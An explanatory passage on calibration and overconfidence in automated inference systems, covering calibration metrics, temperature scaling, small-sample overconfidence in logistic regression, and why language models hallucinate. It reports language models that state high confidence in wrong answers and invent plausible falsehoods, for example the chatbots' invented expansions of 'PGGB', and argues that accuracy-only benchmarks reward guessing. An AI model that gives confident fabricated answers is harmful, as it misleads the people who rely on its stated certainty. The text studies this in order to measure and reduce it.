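# Overconfidence of automated inference systems on thin evidence, and how automation turns data problems into decision failures

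## Confidence, calibration and thin evidence

An automated inference system is any procedure that turns data into an estimate or an answer without a person working through the case. Examples include a fixed rule that computes a debt from tax records, a statistical model that estimates the chance of a disease from a scan, a classifier that labels a building in a satellite photograph, and a language model that answers a question in prose. A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its output being right. People and other programs decide whether to treat, bill, attack or look further according to how certain an output appears. Researchers have often found that confidence is higher than accuracy justifies, though not in every system and not always by much.

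Some systems report their confidence, but many do not. When a rule outputs only "this person owes 2,400 dollars" and an agency sends a letter treating the debt as settled, the rule has an implied confidence of 100%. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by automatic calculation, is an example. A verdict with no stated confidence leaves less room for error than one marked "99%", though it may look more modest.

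### Calibration and how to measure it

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, call a system perfectly calibrated when

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Here X is the data on a case, f(X) is the probability of "yes" that the system outputs, and Y is the truth, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The condition means that among all cases in which the output was p, the share where the answer really was yes is p. For questions with many possible answers, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same condition to whether the chosen answer is right, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the frequency of being right, and underconfidence is the reverse. The definition applies to groups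 of cases, because nobody can tell from a single right or wrong answer whether 0.8 was the proper number.

If a system gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 80 are right, it is overconfident by 0.1 on those answers. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have expected 10 errors, but there were 20.

A reliability diagram shows such gaps by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. A calibrated system lies on the diagonal, and these 100 answers form a point below it, at (0.9, 0.8). Real outputs take many confidence values (0.87, 0.912 and so on), so the analyst first sorts them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For the example, the ECE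 is 0.1. If the system gives another 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 70 are right, average confidence and average accuracy over all 200 are both 0.75, so comparing the averages would reveal no miscalibration. The ECE is still 0.1 because it uses absolute gaps, which don't cancel out, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. In the example, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the mean is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. If the same answers had carried a confidence of 0.8, the score would have been 0.16, the lowest possible when every answer has the same confidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only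 by reporting the probability they believe. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by the Brier score for this reason. But overconfidence accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.17 in the example. The other 0.16 is there because right and wrong answers carried the same confidence. A Brier score by itself is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is overconfident.

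*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) criticises ECE for counting a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. For an overconfident system, that gap means 50% errors instead of the expected 45% at a confidence of 0.55, but 10% instead of 5%, twice as many, at 0.95. The paper's alternative, the calibrated size ratio, adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the number of all answers. A calibrated system scores about 1. The example, with 20 errors in 100 answers at 0.9, scores 20 × 10 / 100 = 2, because a calibrated system would need 200 answers at that confidence to make 20 errors. The paper also proves that a single wrong answer with confidence close enough to 1 can make the ratio arbitrarily large while the ECE stays below 1/N, where N is the number of answers. At a confidence of exactly 1, stated or implied, one error means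 division by zero, which seems appropriate because the system allowed for no errors.

All of these measures need enough cases where the truth is known. If only 8 of 10 answers given with 0.9 confidence are right, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about one time in four. It would get 80 or fewer right out of 100 roughly one time in 500.

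### Accuracy and discrimination

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who states a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Equally calibrated forecasts can also differ in accuracy. If she had to predict rain or dry weather, she would predict dry weather every day and be right 70% of the time. In a town where it rains on half of all days, she would state 0.5 and still be perfectly calibrated, but her predictions would be right only half the time.

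She lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (here, wet days above dry ones), regardless of the numbers themselves. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wet day got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. Hers is 0.5, no better than chance. Suppose a colleague states 0.9 before every wet day and 0.6 before every dry one. His AUROC is a perfect 1, but his ECE is a very poor 0.45 and his Brier score of 0.255 is worse than her 0.21. His forecasts are still the better choice, because relabelling his 0.9 as 1 and his 0.6 as 0 makes them perfect, while no relabelling can improve hers. Martin-Maroto and colleagues show that any relabelling that strictly preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so recalibration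 of that kind can correct the numbers without adding discrimination.

Real systems can resemble the colleague. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then attempt them all. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts. The mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved nine problems, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have scored. The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more and five of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used the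 forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many would be solved.

Two features of the design weaken these numbers somewhat. First, the model picked the problems and kept only those with forecasts of at least 0.5, and selecting high estimates tends to select overestimates. Second, there were only nine successes, and they were not all independent, because one line of argument resolved three linked problems and another resolved two. The third decimal of that AUROC is therefore not meaningful.

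### Where a language model's confidence is found

An image classifier outputs a probability for each label, but a language model outputs text, so the analyst has to decide what to count as its confidence. There are three usual choices.

One way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to read its token probabilities. The model builds text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the question is multiple choice and the whole answer is a letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. For longer answers, it is unclear how to get from the probabilities of tokens to the probability of the answer, because different strings can have the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris" and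 "It's Paris" as answers to a question about the capital of France.

The paper chooses to measure confidence by agreement among repeated samples. This method runs the same question through the model many times, groups the outputs by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten runs answer "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The method requires several runs per question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score high.

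The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number in the prompt. This works on any model, including commercial ones that don't expose token probabilities. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the stated number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt and the model's training to follow instructions.

These readings can disagree, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that sample agreement is well calibrated in base models, meaning models trained only to predict the next token, as long as the answer is a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that training tends to find simple corrections that lower the loss. If answers with 70% agreement were correct only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from the favoured answer would be such a correction. The calibration broke down after instruction tuning by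 reinforcement learning, and also when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The assistants that people use have normally gone through some such tuning, so the good calibration of base models gives limited reassurance about them.

### The finding of 2017, and temperature scaling

The belief that modern neural networks are overconfident goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet, a small network from 1998, with newer deep networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet got 45% of the test pictures wrong but had an ECE of only 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet got 28% wrong, with an ECE of 16.5%. According to Bai and colleagues, a WideResNet on the same data averaged 87% confidence at 72% accuracy. That 15-point gap matches the ECE of 15.0% that Guo and colleagues report. Guo and colleagues suggest a cause but don't claim to have proved it.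 Once a network classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them, and a bigger network has more capacity to do so.

They also popularised a remedy, temperature scaling. A network computes a score zₖ for each class k and then turns the scores into probabilities, exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The analyst chooses the T that maximises the likelihood of the true labels on data held out from training. For a question with two possible answers, a T of about 1.6 turns 0.9 into 0.8, 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.6 into 0.56. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. On the WideResNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 15.0%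 to 2.3%.

Temperature scaling can also fail when evidence is thin. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the held-out set is so small that the classifier makes no errors on it, the best-fitting temperature T is zero and every answer gets a confidence of 1. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

For images, the 2017 finding no longer holds as a general rule. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. The paper also found that results from web photographs transfer poorly to medical images, so a hospital can't assume that such models will be underconfident.

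Whether language models are overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, but they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles. One test asked the models to guess a person's age at death and give the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of the guesses were that close. The researchers think the simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. If so, the average gap of nine points depends largely on the mix of questions. The effect of difficulty also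 limits what temperature scaling can do, because a single temperature cannot lower confidence on hard questions and raise it on easy ones when both started at the same confidence.

Newer models differ widely in calibration. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that comes from guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate of their 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is very weak because its Brier score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 both round to 0.103. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's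 answers had a stated confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of about 98, but about 82% of them were right, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the questions. Overconfidence is therefore common, and worst on hard questions, but one has to measure it for the particular system and kind of question.

### Thin evidence

A probability of 0.5 can reflect randomness or missing information. The next toss of a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, and studying past tosses will not improve that prediction. A traveller who does not know whether a pharmacy opens on Sundays may also put the chance at 0.5, but one phone call would settle it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) uses the standard terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for randomness in the world and "epistemic uncertainty" for the part that more or better data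 would remove.

One way to separate randomness from uncertainty about which model is right is to compare several models that all fit the data seen so far. Suppose two equally credible models forecast the same event. If both give it a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is randomness according to both models. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average is still 0.5, but all of the uncertainty is about which model is right. The formal measure of this second kind of uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. In this example, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits when the models agree and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when they disagree. If none of the models fits the world, their agreement means little. A system that outputs only "0.5" hides the difference between the two cases, so its users can't tell whether to accept the risk or gather more information.

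Thin evidence is evidence too weak to settle the question, and it comes in three kinds.

- Sparse evidence has too few cases. A café with three reviews, all of five stars, may be excellent or may have three loyal friends.
- Incomplete evidence lacks a fact that the answer turns on. A timetable shows a train at 9:10, but only on weekdays, and the traveller has lost track of the day.
- Stale evidence was true once and perhaps is not now. An old address book gives a street where a friend lived eight years ago.

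More of the same data helps only in the café example. A second copy of the timetable will not help identify the day of the week, and ten more address books from the same year will not help find the friend.

A system can be well calibrated even when its evidence is thin. A confidence of 0.55 based on three reviews, for example, may be perfectly calibrated. The system becomes overconfident when the evidence thins out but its confidence stays at 0.95. An evidence state is a question together with the information the system has at that moment. One can require calibration in each evidence state instead of on average, which is a stricter standard and especially important for language models.

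Calibration can also fail when the data change. Temperature scaling relies on the held-out data resembling the data in use. So does the basic form of conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer for a given input does not, as when a clinic that trained its system on adults starts to admit children whose scans mean the same thing. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs typical of that answer do not, as when influenza becomes more common in winter with its usual symptoms. In concept shift, the probability of each answer for a given input changes, as when a new law lowers the income limit for a benefit and an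 income that used to qualify is now too high.

### Data problems and decision failures

A data problem is a record or sample that is wrong, missing, too small or out of date. A decision failure is a harmful action that nobody would have taken if they had considered the weakness of the evidence when deciding. The two often occur together, and the data problem is then only part of the cause of the harm.

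Suppose a water company's file shows an unpaid bill at a flat, but the bill belongs to a tenant who left last year. At one company, a program reads the file and shuts off the water the same night. At another, any file with a recent change of tenant goes to a clerk, who telephones first. Both companies have the same data problem, but only the first company's customer loses water. A data problem has become a decision failure when weighing the weakness of the data would have prevented the harm. That is the case at the first company, because the change of tenant was on file and a telephone call would have revealed the mistake. If the bill had been a skilful forgery that agreed with every other record, it might have fooled the clerk too, and the fault would then lie with the data.

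## Why small samples produce overconfidence

Suppose a new ferry has made three crossings, all on time, and a timetable app has to state the chance that the next one will be on time. The obvious estimate is the share of crossings that were on time, 3/3 = 1. This is called a plug-in estimate, because the app finds the value of the unknown rate that best fits the data, then predicts as if that value were the truth. After only three crossings, the app puts the chance of a late ferry at zero.

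Three punctual crossings are compatible with many rates of punctuality. A ferry that is punctual 80% of the time will be punctual three times in a row about half the time, and one that is punctual 50% of the time will do so one time in eight. An averaged prediction weights each possible rate by its probability given the data. If every rate r between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then after three successes the probability density of r is 4r³, and the average of r is (3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8. For K successes in N trials, the same calculation gives (K+1)/(N+2).

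Both predictions use the same data and the same model of the ferry. They differ by 0.2 because the plug-in estimate leaves out uncertainty about the rate. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, checked the formula with a simulation that picked rates at random, ran a few trials at each and sorted the rates by the number of successes. The rates that produced four successes in four trials averaged 0.83, and those with 16 in 16 averaged 0.94. A plug-in estimate would be 1 in both cases, too high by 0.17 and 0.06 respectively.

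### Logistic regression

Most systems estimate more than a single rate. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how a probability depends on several variables. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the products to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a score of 4.6 gives 0.99. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable, and predictions from those weights are plug-in predictions.

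Maximum-likelihood logistic regression breaks down when the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights completely separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Suppose a clinic measures a blood marker in six patients and finds levels of 2, 3 and 4 in the healthy ones and 6, 7 and 8 in the ill ones. For any positive weight w, the score w × (level − 5) is negative for every healthy patient and positive for every ill one. The patient at 6 gets a 0.73 probability of illness with w = 1, 0.88 with w = 2, and more than 0.9999 with w = 10. Every increase in w makes all six outcomes more probable, so there is no best value, and the result depends on when the software stops. If it stops at w = 10, a new patient with a level of 5.5 gets a 99.3% probability of illness, although the clinic has never seen anyone with a level between 4 and 6. If the data had also included a healthy patient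 with a level of 7, the best weight would have been finite.

Data are usually separable when there are more variables than cases, but they can also be separable when cases outnumber variables. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, studied a problem with very noisy outcomes in which the data stayed separable up to about 2.4 cases per variable. Below that ratio, the fitted weights grow without limit and most outputs approach 0 or 1. The few moderate outputs that remain are no better than coin tosses, with an output of 0.75 corresponding to an actual frequency of 0.5, because enormous weights produce moderate outputs only right at the boundary between the two sides.

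With more data, the classes overlap and the weights are finite, but the model is still overconfident. Bai and colleagues proved that unregularised logistic regression, which puts no penalty on large weights, is overconfident at every stated probability between 0.5 and 1, even when the logistic model is correct and cases far outnumber variables. By symmetry, the probabilities it states below 0.5 are too low. The gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency is roughly a constant times d/n, where d is the number of variables and n the number of cases, so doubling the cases about halves it.

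The theorem assumes independent inputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and it applies in the limit where the number of variables, d, and the number of cases, n, grow in a fixed proportion, with d/n small. Textbook theory holds d fixed while n grows, and in that limit a fitted classifier is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. The newer theory fits the evidence better for moderate numbers of variables. In simulations with 100 variables and between 400 and 10,000 cases, Bai and colleagues found gaps that closely matched their formula. They also found overconfidence when they fitted a multi-class version to 25,000 photographs with 3,072 features each, even though such data are certainly not Gaussian.

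The gap has two causes, inflated weights and a misaligned direction, and both appear in the formula for the actual frequency of "yes" among cases with a stated probability of p:

E[ σ( (‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w\*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

Here w\* is the list of true weights and ŵ the list of fitted ones, both treated as vectors in d dimensions. ‖w\*‖ and ‖ŵ‖ are their lengths, θ is the angle between them, σ⁻¹(p) is the score that corresponds to p, and E is the average over a standard normal random variable Z. Every fitted weight contains a little noise from the sample. Over many variables, this noise makes ŵ too long and turns it away from the direction of w\*. The extra length moves every score further from zero, and the wrong direction makes part of each score reflect accidents of the sample.

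Suppose the true norm is 2, the fitted norm is 2.5 and the cosine of the angle between the true and fitted directions is 0.9. A stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a fitted score of 2.20. The true scores of such cases average only 2.20 × (2/2.5) × 0.9 = 1.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. They also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.436 = 0.87, where 0.436 is the sine of the angle. Because the logistic curve flattens towards 1, below-average scores lower the probability more than above-average scores raise it, and the average probability falls to about 0.80. The inflated norm alone or the misalignment alone would have lowered the actual frequency to about 0.85.

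Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, fitted a model to 4,000 simulated cases with 800 variables and found that the fitted weights were on average about 1.5 times the true ones. Many analysts would accept this sample size, because it provides five cases per variable and common rules of thumb ask for five or ten. That inflation alone turns a true probability of 0.8 into an estimate of 0.89, and one of 0.95 into 0.99.

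The error bars that statistical software prints with the weights are also too narrow in this setting. For variables with no effect, Sur and Candès found that the fitted weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75 across samples, where the classical formula predicts 2.66. A significance test that should flag such a variable once in 10,000 times flagged it almost 14 times as often. An analyst who used the error bars to check whether the data were too thin would therefore get false reassurance.

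The same problem occurs in medical models that predict a patient's risk. According to *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, models fitted to too few patients predict risks for new patients that are, on average, too extreme. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes an early study by Altman and Andersen, who refitted a survival model many times on resampled versions of its data. This gave markedly wider ranges for each patient's risk than the original model alone.

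### Large datasets with thin regions

A dataset with a million records can still have very few that are relevant to a particular case. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, so a million records would average less than one per combination. O'Neill and Costello argue that a model in effect bases each prediction on the subset of records that resemble the new case. In many datasets, the sizes of these subsets roughly follow a power law, with a few large subsets and many small ones.

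In one example, a sample of 100 people contains 16 members of a majority and four members of a minority who share an informative combination of features, and all 20 have the outcome of interest. The plug-in estimate for the next person with those features is 1 for both groups. The averaged estimate is 17/18 (0.94) for the majority and 5/6 (0.83) for the minority, so on these assumptions the plug-in estimate overstates the probability three times as much for the minority.

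O'Neill and Costello studied a different error, in which models predict an outcome less often than it occurs, especially in minorities. They tested decision trees, which sort records into ever smaller groups, on more than 70 subsets of two datasets, one about incomes and one about criminal reoffending. A measure based on small-sample inference correlated with this underprediction at 0.56 in one dataset and 0.85 in the other. These correlations support the view that small subsets affect predictions, but they aren't direct evidence of overconfidence.

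Logistic regression estimates each variable's effect from all the records, not only those that match the case. It assumes that the effect is the same in every group, so data from common groups can improve predictions for rare ones. But if a symptom means something different in children, a model fitted mostly to adults will apply the adult weight to a child, and its prediction may be just as confident.

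An overall calibration score can hide such errors. Suppose a system states a confidence of 0.95 for each of 10,000 cases and is right in 95% of the 9,900 common cases but in only 70 of the 100 rare ones. Its expected calibration error is 0.0025, which looks excellent, but its confidence on the rare cases is too high by 0.25.

### The general argument and its exceptions

The argument from small samples to overconfidence has four premises:

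- The data are compatible with many different settings of the model.
- The system uses the setting that fits best and ignores the others.
- The best-fitting setting tends to give more extreme probabilities than the true one, because it fits some of the noise along with the pattern. (The best-looking of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate for a similar reason.)
- Nothing later in the process corrects the probabilities.

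The first premise is close to a definition of sparse evidence. The other three depend on how people build the system.

Regularisation counters extreme probabilities by penalising large weights during fitting. Even a small penalty of the usual kind gives the clinic with six patients a finite weight. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty will generally reduce calibration error as long as it shrinks the fitted weights without making their direction much less accurate. But Clarté and colleagues found that logistic regression went from overconfident to underconfident as the penalty grew. In most of their settings, choosing the penalty by log loss on validation data (a score that counts confident errors heavily) would produce less overconfidence than choosing it by the number of errors, at almost the same accuracy.

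Choosing the penalty is itself an inference from the data. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compared several methods in simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the event to be predicted. All of the shrinkage methods, which pull weights towards zero, were better calibrated than maximum likelihood, although ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, appeared to shrink them too much. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, point out that the size of the penalty is estimated with uncertainty from the development data, and their title adds that the problem is worst in small samples. Both findings can hold, because a method can improve calibration on average over many simulated datasets and still choose a poor penalty for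 a hospital's one dataset.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities after fitting. Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, replaces the score z with A·z + B and chooses A and B on held-out cases. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) proved that Platt scaling achieves calibration as the held-out set grows without limit, if the inputs are Gaussian and the curve linking scores to probabilities is very similar to the logistic curve. An analyst with little data is unlikely to have a large held-out set. Li and Sur also propose a method that uses the training data to estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights. It rescales the score and averages over random noise, adding more noise when the angle is larger. With the norms and angle of the worked example, this correction changes a probability of 0.90 to 0.80.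 The method's guarantee requires Gaussian inputs with a known covariance, and the analyst must also know the curve linking scores to probabilities.

Bayesian averaging avoids relying on a single setting of the weights, as the averaged prediction did in the ferry example. It multiplies the prediction from every possible set of weights by that set's posterior probability (its probability given the data) and adds up the results. Clarté and colleagues proved that this gives perfect calibration at every level in their problem. With one case for every ten variables, its outputs stayed close to 0.5, as they should with so little data. With ten cases per variable and moderate noise, its error rate was 17.3%, against 17.4% for unregularised logistic regression, so comparing their accuracy would hardly have distinguished the two, even though only the logistic classifier was overconfident.

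The proof assumes that the prior and the model are right. After three successes in three trials, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.8, which is correct on average if all success rates really are equally common. If the trials are daily checks of a well-made lift, and such lifts work on 99% of days, 0.8 is underconfident. If they are a self-declared psychic's guesses at coin tosses, the true rate is 0.5 and 0.8 is badly overconfident. Three trials are too few to outweigh the prior, though a large enough sample would.

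A wrong model can be worse than a wrong prior because more data may not help. Suppose four online directories list a shop as open on Sundays. Each directory is right 80% of the time, and the prior probability that the shop opens on Sundays is 0.5. If the directories are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so the odds become 256 to 1 and the probability is 0.996. If three copied the first, there is only one source and the probability is 0.8. A Bayesian program that assumes independence will output 0.996 in both cases, and a dozen more copies will raise that figure almost to 1.

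The same can happen when none of the hypotheses a model allows is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but a program allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 510 heads and 490 tails, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so the program assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to a false hypothesis. A fair coin produces a lead of at least 20 for one side in more than half of all runs of 1,000 tosses, and longer runs tend to produce larger leads. Other wrong models cause much smaller errors. When Clarté and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to outcomes from a slightly different curve, the gap that remained with abundant data was only about 0.001 at a stated probability of 0.75.

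Full Bayesian averaging often requires too much computation for large models, so engineers use ensembles, which average the probabilities from several trained models. If three models give 0.97, 0.90 and 0.55, their average is about 0.81. Cho's *How to think of uncertainty and calibration … (2)* expresses the uncertainty due to finite data as an average over the training sets one might have drawn. Training each ensemble member on a resampled version of the data can approximate that average. Bai and colleagues report that averaging over models generally reduces overconfidence and preserves or improves accuracy, though how well this holds when the data change is a separate question.

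An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members disagree. Resampling the three punctual crossings always gives three punctual crossings, so every member of the ferry ensemble would put the probability of a punctual crossing at 1, and the average would also be 1. The uniform prior gives 0.8 because it in effect adds one imaginary punctual crossing and one imaginary late one to the sample.

Even without a penalty, the best-fitting setting of a correct model can be underconfident. Bai and colleagues showed that the direction of the error depends on the curvature of the function that turns scores into probabilities. Where this curve bends downwards above 0.5, as the logistic curve always does, the classifier is overconfident when d/n is small. They obtained underconfidence with a curve that bends upwards at first, but in their simulation it occurred only for stated probabilities between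 0.5 and 0.51. No curve of the kind they studied can produce underconfidence at every confidence level, because it has to flatten as it approaches 1. In practice, an excessive penalty is a more likely cause of underconfidence than the shape of the curve.

### Random initialisation

Neural networks may have another source of overconfidence, present before they see any data. Training normally starts from random weights, which produce unequal scores for the different classes, and the network converts these scores into unequal probabilities. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that untrained networks often gave one class a high probability. With ten classes and no data, a calibrated confidence would be 0.1. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the research on 9 April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty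 calibration*, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from the researchers' university, KAIST.

The proposed remedy is a short warm-up before ordinary training. At every step, the researchers feed the network new random noise with new random labels. Since the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the network can lower its loss only by moving all of its probabilities towards 0.1. This gives it a starting point somewhat like a uniform prior.

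In the preprint, Cheon and Paik trained networks with two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Without the warm-up, calibration error was higher for smaller training sets and deeper networks. The warm-up reduced the error in every combination they tested, and reduced it most in deep networks trained on little data. In six-layer networks trained on 4,000 pictures with the warm-up, average confidence and accuracy had no statistically detectable difference. The warm-up also made the networks less confident about photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten classes.

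These experiments are good evidence that the starting weights affect calibration in small networks. An older paper, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), similarly found that networks were better calibrated when they started from weights already trained on another dataset, whichever of the tested datasets supplied those weights. But random initialisation cannot be the general cause of overconfidence. Unregularised logistic regression has a single best set of weights when the data are not separable, and a proper fitting procedure reaches it from any starting point. The overconfidence that Bai and colleagues proved for this model therefore does not depend on initialisation.

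In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that several models were better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning, and that further training made them slightly more accurate but led to much larger calibration errors. This does not contradict the KAIST result, since a network that has trained for a while is no longer in its random initial state, but it suggests that good calibration at the start may not last.

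Cheon and Paik go further than their evidence when they call miscalibration inevitable as networks become more complex. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had already found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, and that the design of the network strongly affected calibration. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used small networks and simple tasks, and ran no test in a real application. They expect the warm-up to work for large language models too, but did not train one.

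## Why language models answer without enough evidence

A language model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but many facts people ask about appear in that text only once or not at all. The model often answers these questions despite having little evidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked where the abbreviation came from.

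Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training on text produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true, and that the share of facts appearing only once in the text sets a minimum for the error rate. They say the errors survive later training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* restates the argument and adds experiments.

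### Errors after training on true text

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining gives the model a probability for every possible piece of text. Kalai and colleagues connect the errors in what it writes to an easier task, which is to look at a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. Their test for this task consists half of true statements from the kind of text the model learns from and half of random false ones. Any language model can take the test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. For every model,

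err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements the model misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the probability the model gives to the set of statements above the threshold and the probability of that set in the text the model learns from.

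Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 dates that could be a woman's birthday, and the model's training data does not include the true one. The model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. That is correct for the 364 false dates, but the true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This matches the error rate of a model that picks dates at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

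A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula accounts for this through δ. If ordinary text always gives the woman's birthday, such a model puts all of its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text. Then δ is 1, and the formula's minimum error rate falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same number would lower the training loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why base models are well calibrated.

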